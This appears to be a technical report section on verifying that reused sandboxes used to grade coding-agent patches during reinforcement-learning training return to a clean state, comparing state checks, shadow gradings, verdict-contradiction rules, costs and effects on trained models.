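An operator who reuses validation environments can test the reset by inspecting the environment's state or by comparing its verdicts with those from other environments. Inspection can catch a leftover change before it affects a reward, but only in the places the operator checks. Comparing verdicts can reveal changes that inspection misses, though not until one has affected the verdict on a patch.

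### Amazon's recorded baseline

Amazon's checked reuse, which made no errors in the planted-residue test, compares each sandbox with a baseline recorded when the sandbox starts. The baseline covers the state that Yan and colleagues had observed test runs changing, and recording it takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds and at most 64 MiB. After each grading, the service restores anything that differs from the baseline and checks again. If the restoration or the second check fails, it deletes the sandbox.

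| Part of the state | The default check covers | The default check skips |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | files, hooks, git configuration | |
| Installed packages | package records and import paths | files more than two directory levels down |
| Other files | selected files in system, home and temporary directories | the remaining files |
| Permissions | | directory permissions, extended attributes, access-control lists |
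| Running state | environment variables, time zone, processes | shared memory |

The default check detects a patch that upgrades a library, because the package record changes, but it could miss a patch that edits one line in a file deep inside the library and leaves the record the same. An optional deep mode also checks the deeper files and shared memory.

An earlier version of the service could miss changes because it relied on git's list of modified files. Some of Amazon's images contain files that were already edited, so those files were on the list from the start. If a test run changed one of them again, the list stayed the same and the check didn't detect the change. The service now records a fingerprint of the files' contents and restores the exact bytes.

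The median check took between 0.23 and 0.51 seconds across Amazon's studies. It runs after grading ends, so it doesn't add to the next patch's acquisition time. How often the sandbox can be reused depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the service needed a fresh sandbox after 8 of 64,199 checks. On SWE-Gym, it needed one after 593 of 2,505 (23.7%), mostly because package records or files built during the tests had changed.

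At the SWE-Gym rate, a limit of nine gradings per sandbox matters little. If each check fails independently with probability *f* = 0.237, the average number of gradings per sandbox is

$$\frac{1-(1-f)^9}{f} \approx 3.8$$

Many of the rejected sandboxes may have been harmless, since a rebuilt file doesn't always change a verdict. The check can't distinguish them from harmful ones, so the operator has to replace them all.

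### State fingerprints for replay

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use a similar comparison for a different purpose. They restart coding agents from intermediate points of failed attempts to find where the attempts went wrong, so they need the sandbox exactly as it was at each point. To recreate it, they rerun the recorded commands in a fresh container. After every command, they compare the printed output and a fingerprint of the state with the originals. The fingerprint consists of the command's return code, Docker's list of changed files outside caches and logs, and git's record of changes to the repository.

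A single mismatch disqualifies an attempt. The researchers wrote 26 rules to mask values that normally vary, such as timestamps and memory addresses, but only 70 of 94 attempts replayed exactly. They attribute the failures to commands that print unpredictable values. A strict comparison can therefore reject a rebuilt sandbox even when its files are correct.

Docker's list covers directories that Amazon's check does not inspect, but it contains only the names of changed files, so two runs that write different contents to the same temporary file have the same fingerprint. The fingerprint also omits processes and environment variables, which Amazon's check includes. Comparing the printed output can reveal some of the differences that the fingerprint misses, because a changed library or setting may alter what a command prints.

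The comparison is easier when the designers control the whole environment. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone for training agents, keeps its full state as structured data, so the software can compare and restore all of it. A sandbox with a shell has no complete description of its state.

After a failed comparison, the operator also has to decide what happens to the run. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents attack industrial controllers, restores each physical controller before a run, reads its values back, and does not start the run if they are wrong. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes a system that sets an episode aside if its state has drifted, instead of attributing the outcome to the model. In training, this prevents the model from receiving a reward of zero because of a faulty sandbox.

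### Matching states that behave differently

A fingerprint can match even when something important differs. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. They restored each state five times and ran a fixed program from it, with no language model. Their fingerprint had detected all 45 deliberate changes to the data it covered.

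When all five copies started with the same random seed, they agreed with one another for all 24 states. But they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not record how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers also restored that position, all the differences disappeared.

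Comparing reused sandboxes only with one another would miss a fault they all share, so the reference has to come from a separate run, for example in a fresh sandbox.

A check can also run too early. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed pairs of runs that used the same small web service. The first run requested a change that took effect up to a quarter of a second later. With shared state, the late change altered the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs, all the pairs with a deliberate delay. With a verified reset, the evaluator waited for the change to finish, restored the original value and checked it before the second run began. None of those 200 pairs was affected.

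The researchers chose the delays, so 150 of 200 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. But the order of the steps matters for any reset. If a background process is about to write a file, a check of the files alone will pass, and the file will then change during the next grading.

### Shadow gradings

A shadow grading repeats a grading in a fresh sandbox, with the same patch and tests, and compares the verdicts. Yan and colleagues used this method in three pairs of 40-step training runs. One run in each pair reused its grading sandboxes up to eight times after a state check, and the other took its grading sandboxes from a warm pool of single-use sandboxes.

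The verdicts agreed for 3,642 of 3,646 gradings in reused sandboxes. As a control, the engineers repeated 2,103 gradings from previously unused sandboxes, and all of those verdicts agreed.

Three of the four disagreements came from one sandbox with an unexplained fault in pytest. This was probably the sandbox described in the previous section, which was defective before its first use. The fourth disagreement came from a flaky test, one whose result can vary even when the code doesn't change. None of the four is a clear case of leftover state.

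The control does not prove that reuse caused the difference either. If four disagreements fell at random among the 5,749 comparisons, all four would be among the reused gradings about 16% of the time (0.634⁴). Three of the four share one cause, which makes the evidence even weaker.

A shadow grading compares only the verdicts for one patch. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final results always matched, even when the runs had differed along the way. Similarly, a changed library can leave one patch's verdict the same but change the next patch's verdict. Grading many different patches makes such a change easier to find, but matching verdicts so far do not mean that the sandbox is in its starting state.

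Repeating the grading of every run would also defeat the purpose of reuse, because each shadow needs a fresh sandbox and another test run. A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate, but it must be large if errors are rare. If 0.1% of verdicts are wrong, independently of each other, an operator needs about 3,000 shadows for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the errors cluster in a few sandboxes, the operator needs more shadows.

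### Contradictory verdicts

Rollouts often submit identical patches, so a comparison needs no extra grading. In the scan for test-configuration files described earlier, 211,625 rollouts produced only 72,496 distinct patches, about one for every three rollouts.

Amazon's service retires a reused sandbox if the sandbox returns no verdict, or if its verdict contradicts one that any sandbox returned earlier for the same patch and tests. The rule does not establish which verdict is right, so the service may retire a healthy sandbox, particularly if a test is flaky.

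Yan and colleagues replayed 69,812 recorded gradings to see what the rule would have done. It retired two of three faulty sandboxes early and prevented three wrong verdicts in reused sandboxes. It also retired three healthy sandboxes after flaky results. The rule increased sandbox creations on SWE-Gym by only 0.12%. A stricter version retired 135 healthy sandboxes and increased creations by 18.7%.

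The rule can't detect a fault the first time a patch appears, because there is no earlier result to contradict, so it is least useful for tasks where every rollout produces a different patch. Three prevented errors are too few to estimate how well it would work elsewhere.

An operator can instead skip grading when a patch repeats. Shen and colleagues store each verdict and reuse it for identical patches. Their 1,200 initial attempts produced 805 distinct patches, so this could avoid up to a third of the gradings without reusing any sandbox. But a wrong verdict then applies to every rollout with that patch, and no later grading can contradict it. To check for unreliable verdicts, the researchers graded a random sample of patches again, and none of the 46 repeat gradings disagreed with the first.

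### The economics of checked reuse

Checked reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% compared with the single-use warm pool (95% confidence interval 22% to 36%). Each sandbox therefore served about 1.4 times as many gradings on average, although the service allowed eight reuses. The pool deleted a sandbox after 300 seconds without a request for its image, so it probably deleted many sandboxes long before they reached the reuse limit.

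Reuse did not make the training runs measurably faster. Steps took 3.0 seconds longer on average with reuse, but the confidence interval runs from 15.5 seconds shorter to 21.6 seconds longer. The learner spent little of its step time waiting for grading sandboxes (1.1% with reuse and 1.0% with the single-use pool), so shortening that wait could not have saved much time.

Creating fewer sandboxes doesn't mean reserving less machine time, because a reused sandbox occupies its processors and memory while it waits for the next patch. In the eight replayed workloads, Yan and colleagues found that reuse needed 2% to 60% more sandbox-hours than warming single-use sandboxes in advance. Creating sandboxes on request always used the fewest. The replays compare reserved capacity, not training speed.

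Reuse makes more sense when creating environments is the bottleneck. On a cluster that is short of network addresses, or whose admission service is overloaded, 29% fewer requests could matter more than the extra idle time. Reuse can also help when startup takes very long, as with LinkedIn's GPU workers. For Amazon's repair tasks, neither condition seems to have held often enough to make reuse the default.

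Du and colleagues also keep a fresh sandbox for every rollout. Setup and verification are occasionally very slow, so their framework gives each stage its own time limit and schedules rollouts asynchronously so that one slow sandbox does not delay a whole batch.

### A pre-registered learning comparison

A grader that is rarely wrong could still change what a model learns, for instance by delaying some rollouts. Amazon's engineers therefore compared the skills of the trained models. They wrote down the design, outcome measure and analysis before the first run. They then did six pairs of training runs, and each run took 150 steps on 16 GPUs.

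One run in each pair kept the original grading method, with a fresh sandbox created for each grading. The other run differed in three ways:

- **Tasks:** The engineers removed three of the 89 training tasks, including the two with tests that an empty patch could pass.
- **Grading:** The run used a pool with checked reuse.
- **Access control:** Sandboxes in the pool required a token for each command.

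After training, each model attempted 112 held-out tasks eight times, and the engineers graded all the attempts in fresh sandboxes. The models trained with the changes solved 46.1% on average and the others solved 48.4%, a difference of 2.33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 4.22). The model trained with the changes scored lower in five pairs and the same in one.

This is weaker evidence of harm than the interval suggests. An exact test that randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference gave *p* = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five non-zero differences. When computed from only the first four or five pairs, the confidence interval included zero.

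The experiment also can't show which of the three changes lowered the scores, if any did. The models trained on different sets of tasks, although the three removed tasks supplied only 2.5% of the verdicts in the original runs. The experiment also used the slow pool described earlier, in which about half of the gradings waited for a new sandbox. The learner spent 13.3% of its step time waiting for grading sandboxes, compared with 4.5% in the original version. Such delays can change which rollouts finish first and how stale they are when the learner uses them.

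Wrong verdicts from leftover state are an unlikely explanation. The engineers ran a shadow grading in a fresh environment for every grading in a reused sandbox and for 30% of those in previously unused pool sandboxes. Only four pairs of verdicts disagreed. All four involved flaky tests, and one came from a previously unused sandbox. A properly sized pool might have performed as well as the original method, but the engineers did not test one in this comparison.

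### Confirming only the passes

An operator could grade every patch in a checked, reused sandbox, then use a fresh one to regrade only the patches that passed. A patch would earn reward only if it passed both times. None of the systems discussed here works this way. Amazon's shadow gradings come closest, but they covered failures as well as passes. The following figures are therefore calculated rather than measured.

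Suppose the state check takes *s* = 0.4 seconds, a fresh sandbox takes *c* = 6.2 seconds to acquire, and a share *p* = 20% of patches pass the first grading. If a reused sandbox is always available, the average overhead per patch is

$$s + pc = 0.4 + 0.2 \times 6.2 = 1.64\ \text{s}$$

instead of 6.2 seconds. The saving shrinks as the model improves. In a recent test run of Amazon's service, 383 of 640 gradings passed, and at that rate of about 60% the overhead would be 4.1 seconds.

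The formula leaves out the second test run for each passing patch. If the tests take *w* seconds, the mixed policy saves total time only when

$$s + w + p(c+w) < c+w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{c-s}{c+w}$$

| Length of the tests | The policy saves time if fewer than this share of patches pass |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 81% |
| 10 seconds | 36% |
| 1 minute | 9% |

With a 20% pass rate, the policy takes longer than grading once in a fresh environment if the tests run for more than about 23 seconds. It therefore suits short checks that rarely succeed, such as running an input to see whether a program crashes. For most full test suites, it is suitable only if the operator mainly wants to create fewer sandboxes.

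Confirming passes in a fresh sandbox removes false passes that depend on leftover state, but not those that the patch itself causes. It also misses every false failure, because a correct patch that fails in the reused sandbox is never run in the fresh one. By the earlier GRPO calculation, a false failure usually does less harm than a false pass. But false failures can still do significant harm when they are common.

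Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how both errors affect the training of a 9-billion-parameter model. They looked for SWE-Gym tasks whose tests reject correct repairs, and counted a task as faulty only if an alternative repair failed when they ran it. They then trained the model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, three times on each set. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the false passes made no detectable difference.

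Those errors came from faulty tests, not leftover state, and three quarters of the false passes remained, so the experiment doesn't show that false passes are harmless. It does suggest that an operator should not ignore false failures just because each seems to waste only one rollout.

Regrading a small random sample of failures can reveal correct patches that were wrongly failed. If the operator also repeats 5% of the failed gradings in fresh sandboxes, the overhead in the example rises from 1.64 to about 1.89 seconds per patch, again not counting the repeated tests. If correct patches turn up in the sample, the operator can use fresh sandboxes for every grading of the tasks they belong to.
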